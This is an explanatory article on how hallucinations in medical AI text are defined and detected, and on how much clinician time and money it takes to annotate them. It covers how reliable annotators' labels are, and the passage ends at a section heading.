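# Automated hallucination detection in healthcare AI, and the cost of human annotation

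## What counts as a hallucination in medical AI text?

A hallucination in medical AI text is a statement in a language model's output that is false or that its source does not support. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can summarize a consultation transcript or a stack of hospital notes in seconds, and the summary usually reads well, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy. Heydari and Alavi (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* that these models work mainly by predicting patterns of language, so a fluent and coherent answer may still be clinically wrong.

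AI tools now draft several kinds of medical text. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and some also draft referral or discharge letters. Other tools write discharge instructions, summarize long charts or draft replies to patients' messages. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 30% of physicians reported using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes, 28% for chart summaries and 19% for draft replies to patients. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also includes radiology reports among the texts on which researchers already test models for hallucination.

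### Faithfulness and factuality

The definition of hallucination covers failures of faithfulness and of factuality. A text is faithful if it agrees with its source, such as a patient's record or a consultation transcript, and factual if it agrees with established medical knowledge, whatever the source contains.

A summary fails on faithfulness if it says a patient has a "throat infection" when the record describes a blocked nose and a sore throat due to Covid-19. Tejas Naik gave this example in MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?*. Naik worked on a 2024 study in which the healthcare AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst examined 100 machine-written summaries. Naik explained that a doctor who trusts this summary may prescribe the wrong medicine, and the patient may overlook the danger to elderly relatives. The phrase looks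 plausible by itself, so only a reader who checks the record can see that the Covid-19 diagnosis is missing.

As an example of a factuality error, Kim and colleagues reprint the case of a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and is being tested for Lyme disease. A model asked for the next best step answered tetracycline, but amoxicillin is the safe and effective treatment in pregnancy. To catch this mistake, a checker has to know which antibiotics suit a pregnant patient, because her record doesn't contain that information.

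A text can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks summaries against hospital records, and acknowledges as a limitation that those records contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages copied forward. A summary that repeats such a passage is faithful but false. A scribe might also add sound medical advice that nobody gave during the consultation, which would make the note factual but unfaithful.

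### How a text departs from its source

Clinical summaries and notes always have a source, so the first test is whether they are faithful to it. They can fail in quite different ways.

A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the source. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Prescribe amoxicillin for the infection" when the notes document a severe allergy to penicillin, the drug class that includes amoxicillin.

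An unsupported addition is a statement with no counterpart in the source. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes the case of Rebecca Green, who agreed to let a urologist's AI system document her appointment. The letter sent to her family doctor said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist could not explain how the claim got in, beyond an apparent error in dictation or transcription. Speech recognition can produce such errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that in their own clinic the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence saying that the patient was having no fun.

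Over-general statements are harder to classify. They agree with the source but leave out a detail that mattered. Naik's "throat infection" could be an example, because Covid-19 is an infection and the summary didn't specify which infection it was.

An omission is a fact established in the source but missing from the output. In Naik's example, a summary leaves out a documented drug allergy, and a doctor then prescribes the drug. An omission is not a hallucination under the definition above, because it adds no unsupported statement, but it can do as much harm. It is also harder to catch. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, the reader has to notice that something is missing, with nothing on the page to correct.

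These types of error are less distinct than their names suggest. In another case that Kim and colleagues reprint, a patient with chest pain denies edema (swelling from trapped fluid) in the record, but the model's summary says she denies "leg swelling". They list this as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. That seems harsh, since a patient who denies edema altogether has also denied it in her legs. The summary is narrower than the record, and many clinicians would accept it.

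### Three verdicts

To check a long text, researchers usually split it into short statements of one fact each, called atomic claims, and give each claim a verdict. Chung and colleagues use three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the patient's record fully corroborates it. It is *not supported* if the record contradicts it or supports only part of it. It is *not addressed* if the record does not mention it.

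One published example is the summary of a hospital stay for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The summary broke down into 30 claims, and the system marked 27 as supported. It marked two as not supported, including the claim that he was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff intubated him for a procedure. The system marked the remaining claim, that he had arrived vomiting, as not addressed.

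The remaining claim was a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The system marked it "not supported". Its stated reason was that the retrieved notes did not mention cardiomyopathy, although they did show extensive heart trouble. Under the definitions, a claim that the record does not mention should be marked "not addressed". The verdict can be defended by treating the other heart trouble as partial support, but the example shows how hard it can be to tell the two labels apart.

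Chung and colleagues distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims it never mentions because a clinician would act differently on each. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unmentioned one may be an invention or something the doctor learned at the bedside and wants to add. Where this difference does not matter, a study can merge the two into a single negative verdict.

Fact-checkers of health claims on the web and in the scientific literature use a similar scheme. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) catalogues datasets with the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". "Refutes" is narrower than "not supported", which also includes partly correct claims, so results under the two schemes are not directly comparable.

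Neither scheme covers every error described above. An over-general claim will often count as supported because the record does support it, and an omission gets no label because there is no claim to judge.

### Narrow and broad definitions

How many hallucinations a study finds depends heavily on what its researchers count as one. The Mendel and Amherst team defined them narrowly, as content that was "incorrect or too general according to information in the source clinical notes", as quoted by Clinical Trials Arena. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3 each summarise the same 50 detailed medical notes. Of GPT-4o's 50 summaries, 21 contained incorrect information and all 50 contained over-general information. Llama-3's figures were 19 and 47. The share of GPT-4o's summaries with a hallucination is therefore 42% if only incorrect information counts and 100% if over-general information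 counts too.

The unit of counting also matters. MedCity News reports the same study's results as individual inconsistencies, with 444 for GPT-4o, or nearly nine per summary.

Researchers at the US National Library of Medicine defined hallucination broadly in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026). They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained plausible but nonfactual content or fabricated information, if it was inaccurate, irrelevant or made no factual sense, or if it did not follow the instructions. They had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama write questions and answers from passages in medical textbooks, and medically trained annotators checked the results against those passages. By their count, 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%) contained a hallucination.

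They argue for a broad definition, starting from the fact that the field has not settled on any definition. Each narrower definition describes a failure that a clinician could plausibly encounter, but none covers them all. They hold that, when safety is at stake, leaving out a harmful output because it doesn't meet a narrow criterion is worse than counting a few outputs too many.

That is a good reason if the aim is to decide whether a model is fit for clinical use, but it helps less with building a detector. A program that compares claims with a patient's record might find an unsupported diagnosis, but it has no obvious way to detect that a true statement is irrelevant. The broad definition also doesn't simply contain the narrow one, because it does not explicitly list over-general statements, which make up much of the Mendel count. The 19.7% and the 42% therefore measure different things,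 and nobody can conclude from them that textbook answers are safer than summaries.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. Kim and colleagues include any misleading medical content that a model generates. Sun and colleagues use origin to distinguish hallucination from the ordinary errors people make in clinical notes and from misinformation that spreads among the public, though they allow that a model's invention can become either. Heydari and Alavi, whose review covers literature up to July 2026, found no consensus on the definition or even on whether "hallucination" is a suitable word. They say this makes it hard to compare studies, estimate how common the problem is and judge whether a remedy works.

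### Scoring a detector

A hallucination detector flags suspect statements for a person to review. To score one, researchers need labels that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. These labels usually come from clinicians who have marked the hallucinations by hand, a process called annotation. In an imaginary example, a detector screens 1,000 statements, 50 of which clinicians have labelled as hallucinations.

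| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Error-free | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Medical papers often call it sensitivity. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are real errors, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of error-free items that the detector flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Specificity is the share of error-free items that it doesn't flag, here 90%.

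A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds tolerable, yet seven flags in ten are wrong. The reason is that error-free statements outnumber hallucinations by nineteen to one, so a small share of them still swamps the real finds. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of statements that are hallucinated, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the same detector screens text from a worse model, one that hallucinates in 20% of its statements, precision rises to 67%. Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the text it screens, and it will fall as the models that write the text improve. Accuracy is even more misleading. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 950 of the 1,000 statements correctly, giving it 95% accuracy and zero recall.

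In the table, a clinician who reads only the flagged statements reads 135 of the 1,000 statements but misses ten hallucinations.

### The clinician who signs

At present, the usual safeguard is human review. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check an AI scribe's notes and letters before anything enters the record, and makes them responsible for keeping that record correct. Australia's commission on health-care safety, ACSQHC, also requires review of every output, and its *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as accurate and complete.

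*For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review is difficult because wrong statements look much like right ones. The annotators at the National Library of Medicine gave 98.8% of the textbook items the top score for clinical relevance, including most of those that they or their colleagues marked as hallucinated. Doctors also lack the time and training to act as fact-checkers, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. Chung and colleagues say clinicians' vigilance alone cannot guarantee the accuracy of long machine-written texts. In Green's case, the patient found the mushrooms after the letter had gone out.

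*For the record* summarises simulations in which clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. The Mendel and Amherst team had clinicians label every hallucination in a summary of about 500 words, which took a well-trained clinician 92 minutes on average. The tasks differ, and nobody expects a doctor to annotate each letter before signing it, but the gap raises the question of how much a reader can find in a few minutes, and whether such review can keep up as the volume of drafts grows.

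## How much clinician time does it take to annotate hallucinations?

Published timings for one reader to annotate a machine-written summary range from about 12 minutes to an hour and a half. Much of that range is due to the length of the summary. The time also depends on how much of the patient's record the reader has to search, and whether the reader judges every claim or only marks the errors.

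### One annotation, step by step

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a detailed protocol for annotating summaries written for patients, illustrated with an invented case. The notes describe a woman with heart disease and diabetes who takes the diabetes drug metformin. According to a Llama model's summary, she had a mild pneumonia and should increase her metformin to 1000 mg twice a day.

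The annotator first reads the source, which here is the "brief hospital course", the section of a discharge summary that describes the stay for other clinicians. The annotator then breaks the summary being checked into claims, mentally or with software, and looks for each one in the source. Here, the source mentions pneumonia but doesn't describe it as mild, and nothing in it supports the new metformin dose. Unsupported claims like these probably take the longest to check, because the annotator has to go through the whole source before concluding that a claim has no basis, but can stop searching for a supported claim once it turns up.

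The annotator then gives each error one of eleven labels. Nine are for kinds of unsupported fact, such as a condition or a time, one is for facts that contradict the source, and one is for incorrect facts. Annotators don't mark general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" as an error, even when the source contains nothing like it, because summaries for patients normally include such advice.

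Severity has to be judged separately, because this protocol counts an invented drug dose that could injure someone and an invented "mild" that probably won't as one hallucination each. When Colelough and colleagues compared eight models, they had clinicians tag every answer as Good, Okay or Bad, a coarse measure of how much the errors matter.

The last step is to settle disagreements. Hegselmann and colleagues had two annotators work separately and then discuss their labels until they agreed. Chung and colleagues built a dataset called VeriFact-BHC to test their fact-checking system. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority verdict was used. For 478 statements, all three gave different verdicts. Two more clinicians then reviewed each of these statements, and a third joined them if they couldn't agree.

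None of these steps finds omissions. To count omissions, Hegselmann and colleagues also had their annotators mark the key facts in the source and check which ones the summary lacked.

### Measured times

Hegselmann and colleagues used two annotators, both sixth-year German medical students already working in a hospital. Each spent 30 hours annotating 100 summaries written by doctors and 6 hours reaching agreement. For another 100 summaries, written by language models, each spent 20 hours annotating and 4 hours reaching agreement. Excluding discussion, each annotator averaged 18 minutes per doctor-written summary and 12 minutes per model-written one. The paper's headline figure is 70 hours per annotator, 10 more than the sum of these hours. Training on practice examples may explain some of the difference.

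The machine-written batch went faster partly because five models had summarized the same 20 hospital stays, so the annotators had only 20 sources to read instead of 100. If checking a summary took equally long in both batches, reading a source took 7.5 minutes and checking a summary took 10.5. These estimates are rough because the machine-written batch also contained fewer hallucinations to mark (114 versus 286).

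Clinical Trials Arena reported that the Mendel and Amherst team averaged 92 minutes per summary, but those summaries were much longer and had many more errors. MedCity News reports 444 inconsistencies in GPT-4o's 50 summaries and 325 in Llama-3's 50. That is nearly eight per summary, or one for every 12 minutes of a clinician's time. Mendel's press release (2024) lists far fewer, 67 for GPT-4o and 46 for Llama-3. Those figures probably count affected summaries rather than individual errors, since each model wrote 50 summaries and no entry in the company's table exceeds 44.

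VeriFact-BHC has the most precise timings, because labelling software recorded them. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours giving 13,290 statements three labels each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. They saw one statement at a time, without the text it came from, and searched a PDF of the patient's notes for evidence.

Total clinician time also works out at 16 hours per patient. Chung and colleagues had two accounts of each patient's hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by a model. They split both accounts twice, once into sentences and once into atomic claims. Three clinicians labelled everything, each spending about 5.4 hours per patient.

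The workload depends heavily on whether clinicians annotate sentences or atomic claims. The same accounts yielded 4,182 sentences but 9,108 atomic claims. Some of the claims were not worth checking. For example, the language model that did the splitting took a sentence listing several tests and findings and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan cannot show.

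Colelough and colleagues' annotators had an easier search because each textbook question and answer appeared beside the single paragraph it was based on. The questions came in seven formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and short answer. Second annotators, who could not see the first judgement, checked about 45% of the items, and two adjudicators resolved conflicts. The hallucination rate was 19.7% (95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%). Annotators averaged 2.05 minutes per judgement across this experiment and the comparison of eight models, though the time varied greatly by task.

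Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) give a similar figure in *MEDHALU*, which tested whether people could spot errors that the researchers had used a model to insert into answers to health questions. They recruited 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and gave each of them two hours to check 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes per answer.

### The price of checking

Colelough and colleagues conclude that verification costs more than ten times as much as automatic generation. To show how expensive expert review is, they say that an earlier dataset cost about $9 per item to generate and that clinicians accepted 19% of the items. The original figures support their argument, but they mean something different from what Colelough and colleagues describe.

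*RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) pairs questions a doctor might ask with recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in the UK. Six medical students, one of them already a first-year junior doctor, wrote 1,150 pairs, and GPT-3.5 produced about 100,000 more for $14. Four of the six then checked 800 human-written pairs and 400 machine-written ones, without knowing which were which. They kept a pair only if the question was completely plausible and the recommendation completely answered it.

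They kept 230 of the 1,200 pairs (19%). The rate was 13% for the model's pairs and 22% for the students'. Checking cost $1.21 per pair, or about $9 for each model-written pair kept, almost none of which was spent on generating the pairs. Each student-written pair they kept cost $17, because the students also had to be paid to write it. Producing all 100,000 model-written pairs cost $14, but checking them all would have cost about $121,000.

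As models make fewer errors, annotators spend more time per error found, because they still have to check the correct claims. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, counting both annotators and their discussions, each hallucination took about 15 minutes of expert time in the doctor-written summaries and 25 in the machine-written ones. GPT-4, tested without any example summaries, produced only nine hallucinations in 20 summaries. If those summaries took as long to annotate as the rest of the batch, each hallucination took more than an hour of expert time.

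### The cost formula

The cost of an annotation project is roughly

cost = outputs × claims per output × annotators per claim × minutes per claim × hourly pay ÷ 60 + adjudication.

Adjudication is the extra time spent on settling disagreements. Minutes per claim includes a share of the time spent reading the source.

This formula shows why times per summary differ so much. Only Chung and colleagues counted claims, and their two kinds of account averaged about 18 atomic claims per 100 words. The table's claim counts for the other summaries are estimates based on that density.

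| Study | Words per text | Claims per text | Minutes per text, one reader | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues, machine-written summaries | 134 | 24 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Mendel and Amherst | 500 | 90 | 92 | 1.0 |
| Chung and colleagues, atomic claims only | 250 | 46 | 110 | 2.4 |

The Mendel and Amherst summaries took nearly eight times as long to annotate as those in the first row. By these estimates, they contained almost four times as many claims, and each claim took about twice as long. The source texts may explain the difference in time per claim. Hegselmann and colleagues deliberately kept theirs to 4,000 characters, about a page and a half, while the other team worked from detailed medical notes.

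The clinicians in the last row had the slowest task because they had to search all of a patient's notes except the final discharge summary and record a verdict on every statement, including the true ones. Someone annotating a whole summary can move past an obviously correct sentence without recording a verdict.

Three of the figures per judgement lie between 2 and 2.4 minutes, but this agreement looks like a coincidence because the units differ. In VeriFact-BHC, a judgement was a verdict on one short statement after a search through a hospital record. For Colelough and colleagues, it could be a check of an answer against a single paragraph, or a grade for one model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues had people check a whole answer, and their 2.4 minutes is the time they allowed. The table's first two rows suggest that a claim can take a minute or less when the reader already knows the source.

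### A worked example

The example below values clinicians' time at $100 an hour, the rate used in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). *ClinicalMC* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decision-making, paid clinicians $50–100 an hour and medical students $5–20. A hospital's real cost could well be higher, since an hourly fee leaves out overheads and the clinician's lost time with patients.

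The other assumptions are 2.4 minutes per claim and 30 claims per text, as in the published summary of the man with the infected bile duct. A research team wants three labels per claim for 100 summaries. A hospital produces 1,000 notes a day and wants one reader to check each note in full.

| | 100 summaries, three readers | 1,000 notes a day, one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 9,000 | 30,000 a day |
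| Clinician hours | 360 | 1,200 a day |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $36,000 | $120,000 a day |
| Cost at $20 an hour | $7,200 | $24,000 a day |

Adjudication adds little time or cost for the research team. In VeriFact-BHC, 3.6% of statements received three different verdicts. At that rate, two more clinicians would review 108 of the 3,000 claims, which would take about nine hours and cost roughly $900, not counting any discussion. This brings the total to about $37,000, or $370 per summary.

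The hospital would need 150 clinicians annotating notes full-time, eight hours a day, assuming each note takes 72 minutes. It would need 25 clinicians at 12 minutes per note, the fastest rate in the studies above, and about 190 at 92 minutes. The assumed 72 minutes is 16 times the 4.5 minutes that clinicians spent editing each draft note in the simulations described earlier.

Generating the notes costs far less than reviewing them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports $15,000 of computing for about 57,000 notes, or 26 cents each. Many of those notes covered only short stretches of a consultation, so a full note might cost more. At that price, generating 1,000 notes costs $260, while the cheapest review above, at 12 minutes a note, costs $20,000 for the same number, so "more than ten times" is a cautious description of the gap.

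### Is cost the bottleneck?

Mendel presented automated detection as a way to avoid the cost and time of human annotation, and tested its system, Hypercube, as a first step before expert review. TechTarget's *Framework to help detect healthcare AI hallucinations* reports that the research team wants more work on automatic detection for the same reason. Colelough and colleagues call expert oversight the dominant cost barrier to deployment.

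The cost of annotating a test set seems ordinary for a research grant or a software company. At $100 an hour, VeriFact-BHC's 1,618 hours would cost about $162,000, and the 120 hours of labelling and discussion that Hegselmann and colleagues report would cost $12,000. Agarwal and colleagues paid $18 an hour, so 30 people for two hours came to about $1,080. Some teams don't hire annotators. The clinicians who labelled VeriFact-BHC, for example, all co-wrote the paper, as did the two medical students.

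Clinicians' availability may limit annotation more than cost does. Shah and colleagues' 20 clinicians took five months to supply 919 hours, or about two hours a week each. A company that updates its model every few weeks cannot wait five months for annotations of each version, whatever it is willing to pay.

The claim does hold for checking every note in a hospital. Each term in the formula offers a possible saving, but most of these savings have drawbacks.

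Hiring annotators at $20 an hour would cut the hospital's bill from $120,000 a day to $24,000, but it would still have to find 150 people who can do the job well. Agarwal and colleagues compared their medically trained annotators with laypeople on the same kind of answers. The trained group scored 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. This is a reason not to use the general public, but it is little evidence about senior medical students, whom Hegselmann and colleagues treated as experts. Students may also need permission to see the data, as both of theirs needed formal clearance to read even de-identified hospital notes.

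Shorter sources also save time, but they change what counts as a hallucination. Hegselmann and colleagues could not expect annotators to read the whole record, so they treated the brief hospital course as the only source of truth about the patient. Details in a doctor's summary that came from elsewhere in the notes therefore counted as hallucinations. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the count for doctor-written summaries. A time limit would lower the count, since hurried readers presumably miss more errors. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors had ten minutes to review each patient's record. At that rate, the hospital in the example would need 167 hours of clinician time a day.

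Sampling is by far the most effective way to reduce annotation work when the aim is to measure an error rate. Suppose that one note in ten contains a hallucination. A random sample of 385 notes would estimate that share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. At 72 minutes each, reading them would take 462 hours and cost about $46,000. Even a hospital that produces a million notes would need a sample hardly any larger. But sampling doesn't help patients whose notes fall outside the sample, so a hospital that wants to catch errors before they reach the record needs a way to check every note.

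A developer who tests successive versions of a system can also reuse expert work. Shah and colleagues had clinicians write a rubric for each of 823 test cases, a weighted list of what a good note on that case should contain. Each rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes to write and cost about $29.50. A language model then used the rubrics to score seven versions of an AI scribe, with no further clinician time for each score. The method doesn't help with notes on new patients, because their cases have no rubrics.

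The last factor in annotation time is the number of annotators per claim. Colelough and colleagues saved money by having fewer than half of their items read twice. VeriFact-BHC would have taken about 540 hours instead of 1,618 if one clinician had labeled each statement rather than three, but each label would have been one person's opinion.

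## How far do clinicians agree, and how reliable are their labels?

Two clinicians who check the same machine-written statement against the same record usually agree, mainly because most statements are plainly correct. They agree far less on which statements are wrong, and a detector's recall and precision both depend on those labels.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is easy to understand, but two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time, and very often if both used one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

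κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

"Observed" is the percent agreement written as a fraction. "Chance" is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 statements and each flags 50, with only 25 in common. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither flags, or 95% of the statements. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so κ is only 0.47. If each had flagged half of the statements, the same 95% agreement would have given a κ of 0.90.

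Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low κ is informative in this example, although some statisticians treat a low κ on lopsided labels as an artefact. When one clinician flagged a statement, the other flagged it only half the time. Gwet's AC1, an alternative score, is 0.94 here because it assumes that chance agreement is small when one label dominates. A high AC1 on mostly correct text is therefore weak evidence that clinicians agree on the errors.

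Two measures of agreement can give very different scores for the same dataset. In ClinIQLink, the set of textbook questions and answers from the US National Library of Medicine, pairs of annotators judged whether items were valid and disagreed on 69 of 1,679. Colelough and colleagues report 0.92 for weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and 0.23 for Fleiss κ, which allows any number of annotators. They attribute the low figure to skewed labels and consider weighted κ more informative.

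That explanation is incomplete. If the validity labels were binary, as the paper indicates, there were no near misses to credit. The formula gives 0.92 for 95.9% agreement if chance agreement is set at 50%, which would suit evenly split labels but not these. The Fleiss κ varied by question format, from 0.84 for true/false items to slightly below zero for three of the others. For short-answer questions it was −0.019, with 15 disagreements in 410 pairs. With two labels, that value is possible only if the two annotators never gave the rarer label to the same item. The labels were indeed skewed, but it also seems that whenever one annotator objected to an item, the other did not.

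### Agreement on the statements that someone calls wrong

In VeriFact-BHC, three clinicians gave each statement one of the three verdicts described earlier. The table shows the average agreement that Chung and colleagues reported between pairs of clinicians.

| Text and unit | All statements | Statements with at least one "not supported" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
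| Machine-written, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

For claims from machine-written summaries, AC1 falls from 0.88 in the first column to 0.09 in the second.

Part of the drop in the second column comes from how the statements were selected. Choosing only statements that at least one clinician called "not supported" removes every statement that all three called "supported", and those are the easy agreements. Even good annotators would show low agreement on such a selection. For example, if three clinicians each catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 5% of correct statements, in a text where 5% of statements are hallucinated, any two of them will agree on 90% of all statements but on only 46% of those that at least one of the three flagged.

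The real figures are even lower. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so a group of statements that all split this way would score 33.3%. All four figures in the second column are close to that, so few verdicts can have been unanimous. The group contains 3,402 statements, including all 478 on which the clinicians gave three different verdicts. Those counts and the published percentages imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the group, or roughly 140 to 270 of all 13,290 statements.

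In some of these disagreements, clinicians agree that there is a problem but differ on whether it is "not supported" or "not addressed", which are easy to confuse. Confusion is especially likely with the doctor-written accounts, because the doctors knew things from other wards, clinics and bedside conversations that are not in the available notes.

Some statements were also impossible to judge properly. Chung and colleagues classed 19.8% of the sentences from doctor-written accounts as invalid because they were incomplete or vague, or were instructions or questions, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims from the same accounts. Even a valid sentence can contain one supported and one unsupported claim, and the annotator must give both a single verdict.

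### Marking errors in running text

Finding the errors in a whole summary is harder than judging a list of statements. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, the two medical students' final joint list averaged 2.86 hallucinations per doctor-written summary. Both students had independently marked 1.55 of these, or 54%, but they had chosen different error types for more than a third of the hallucinations they both marked. In the machine-written summaries, both had marked 0.67 of 1.14 hallucinations per summary, or 59%.

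The paper's breakdown also shows how many hallucinations a single reader misses. Of the 286 on the joint list for the 100 doctor-written summaries, one student had found 202 (71%) and the other 239 (84%). Each also withdrew about 15% of their original marks during discussion.

Both students probably missed some of the same hallucinations. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives an estimate of 202 × 239 ÷ 155, or about 311 hallucinations, including 25 that neither student marked. The true number is likely to be higher, because the method assumes that the students' misses were unrelated, whereas subtle errors are harder for both to spot.

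Annotators can agree well on the number of errors but poorly on their location. Hegselmann and colleagues compared the students' error counts per summary using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and found 0.83 for machine-written summaries and 0.63 for doctor-written ones. The overlap between the passages the students marked, measured as an F1 score, was 0.44 for machine-written summaries and 0.48 for doctor-written ones. Part of that gap is superficial, since two people can mark different words for the same error.

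Clinicians also differ on how bad an answer is. When Colelough and colleagues had clinicians tag answers as Good, Okay or Bad, the average weighted κ was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the question format. When the same clinicians ranked eight models' answers from best to worst, their rankings were barely related, with an average Kendall's τ between 0.06 and 0.18 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order).

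Written criteria may improve agreement. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two language models grade how much possible errors in a note would matter. The models agreed on 66% of grades, but κ was only 0.18. With a written rubric, which included criteria such as whether the next clinician might act differently because of the error, κ was 0.66. The second comparison used a different pair of models and more items, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. A clinician who was not involved in the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings, matching the rubric-based grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

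### Planted errors

Agarwal and colleagues report a much higher average κ of 0.83 for MedHalu's planted errors, which they call almost perfect. This κ measures how well the experts' answers matched the errors that the researchers had a model plant, not how well two experts agreed with each other. Some of the planted errors were also glaring, such as an answer that blamed pneumonia on cold air and dairy products.

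The κ of 0.83 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy figures. On MedHalu's three question sets, experts correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination 81%, 59% and 73% of the time. κ can never exceed the observed agreement, so a κ of 0.83 cannot describe those yes-or-no judgements. About 74% of the answers in the full dataset contain a planted error, so a reader who said "yes" every time would have scored about as well as the experts on one set and better on another. The accuracy figures are the safer guide to how well these experts detected errors.

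### What a majority vote buys

Adding annotators is the usual remedy for unreliable labels. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939.

The vote therefore reduces the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 6%. Five annotators would reduce it to just under 3%, but would take more of clinicians' time.

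But annotators' errors are not independent, because they all read the same material and some of it is hard for everyone. In the notes behind VeriFact-BHC, placeholders replaced names and dates, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that this made some passages unclear and led to wrong labels. All three annotators of a statement saw the same placeholders. Annotators may also miss the same sentence deep in a long record, or read an ambiguous instruction the same way.

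Suppose that nine-tenths of the statements are easy, and that each annotator is right on 90% of those but only 40% of the hard ones. Average accuracy is still 85%. The majority vote is now right 91% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time on the hard statements, which is worse than a single annotator. Almost three-quarters of the remaining wrong labels are on the hard statements, which probably include subtle hallucinations.

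A majority label is best understood as a summary of opinion. The dataset's current release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements, slightly fewer than the original paper reports. Its documentation describes the labels as the "average judgement" of 27 clinicians, who may differ in how they search a record, how they interpret it and how much evidence they require. That description is fair, though researchers then treat the labels as ground truth.

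### Are clinicians' own notes a reliable standard?

Some studies avoid labelling by comparing a machine-written note with one that a clinician wrote about the same consultation. This works only if the clinician's note is right. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such reference notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

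More than half were omitted facts. The rest, about 4.8 and 3.0 per note, were errors, unsupported statements and tentative remarks turned into firm ones. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

A language model, not a panel of clinicians, did the auditing, and it applied a strict standard. The notes in PriMock57 are short by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. Fox and colleagues also work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools. They tested how well their method extracts facts from transcripts of consultations composed for the study. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down, but the model's lists averaged 42 required facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the human lists. The test is good evidence that the method misses few facts, but not that everything it reports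 is a real fault.

The 100% figure therefore depends on how strictly the auditor defined a discrepancy. Even if half of the reported discrepancies were trivial or mistaken, each note would still contain several real ones, enough to distort a comparison against it. An AI scribe could be marked as hallucinating when it correctly recorded a fact missing from the reference note, and marked as accurate when it repeated the clinician's mistake.

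### What noisy labels do to a detector's score

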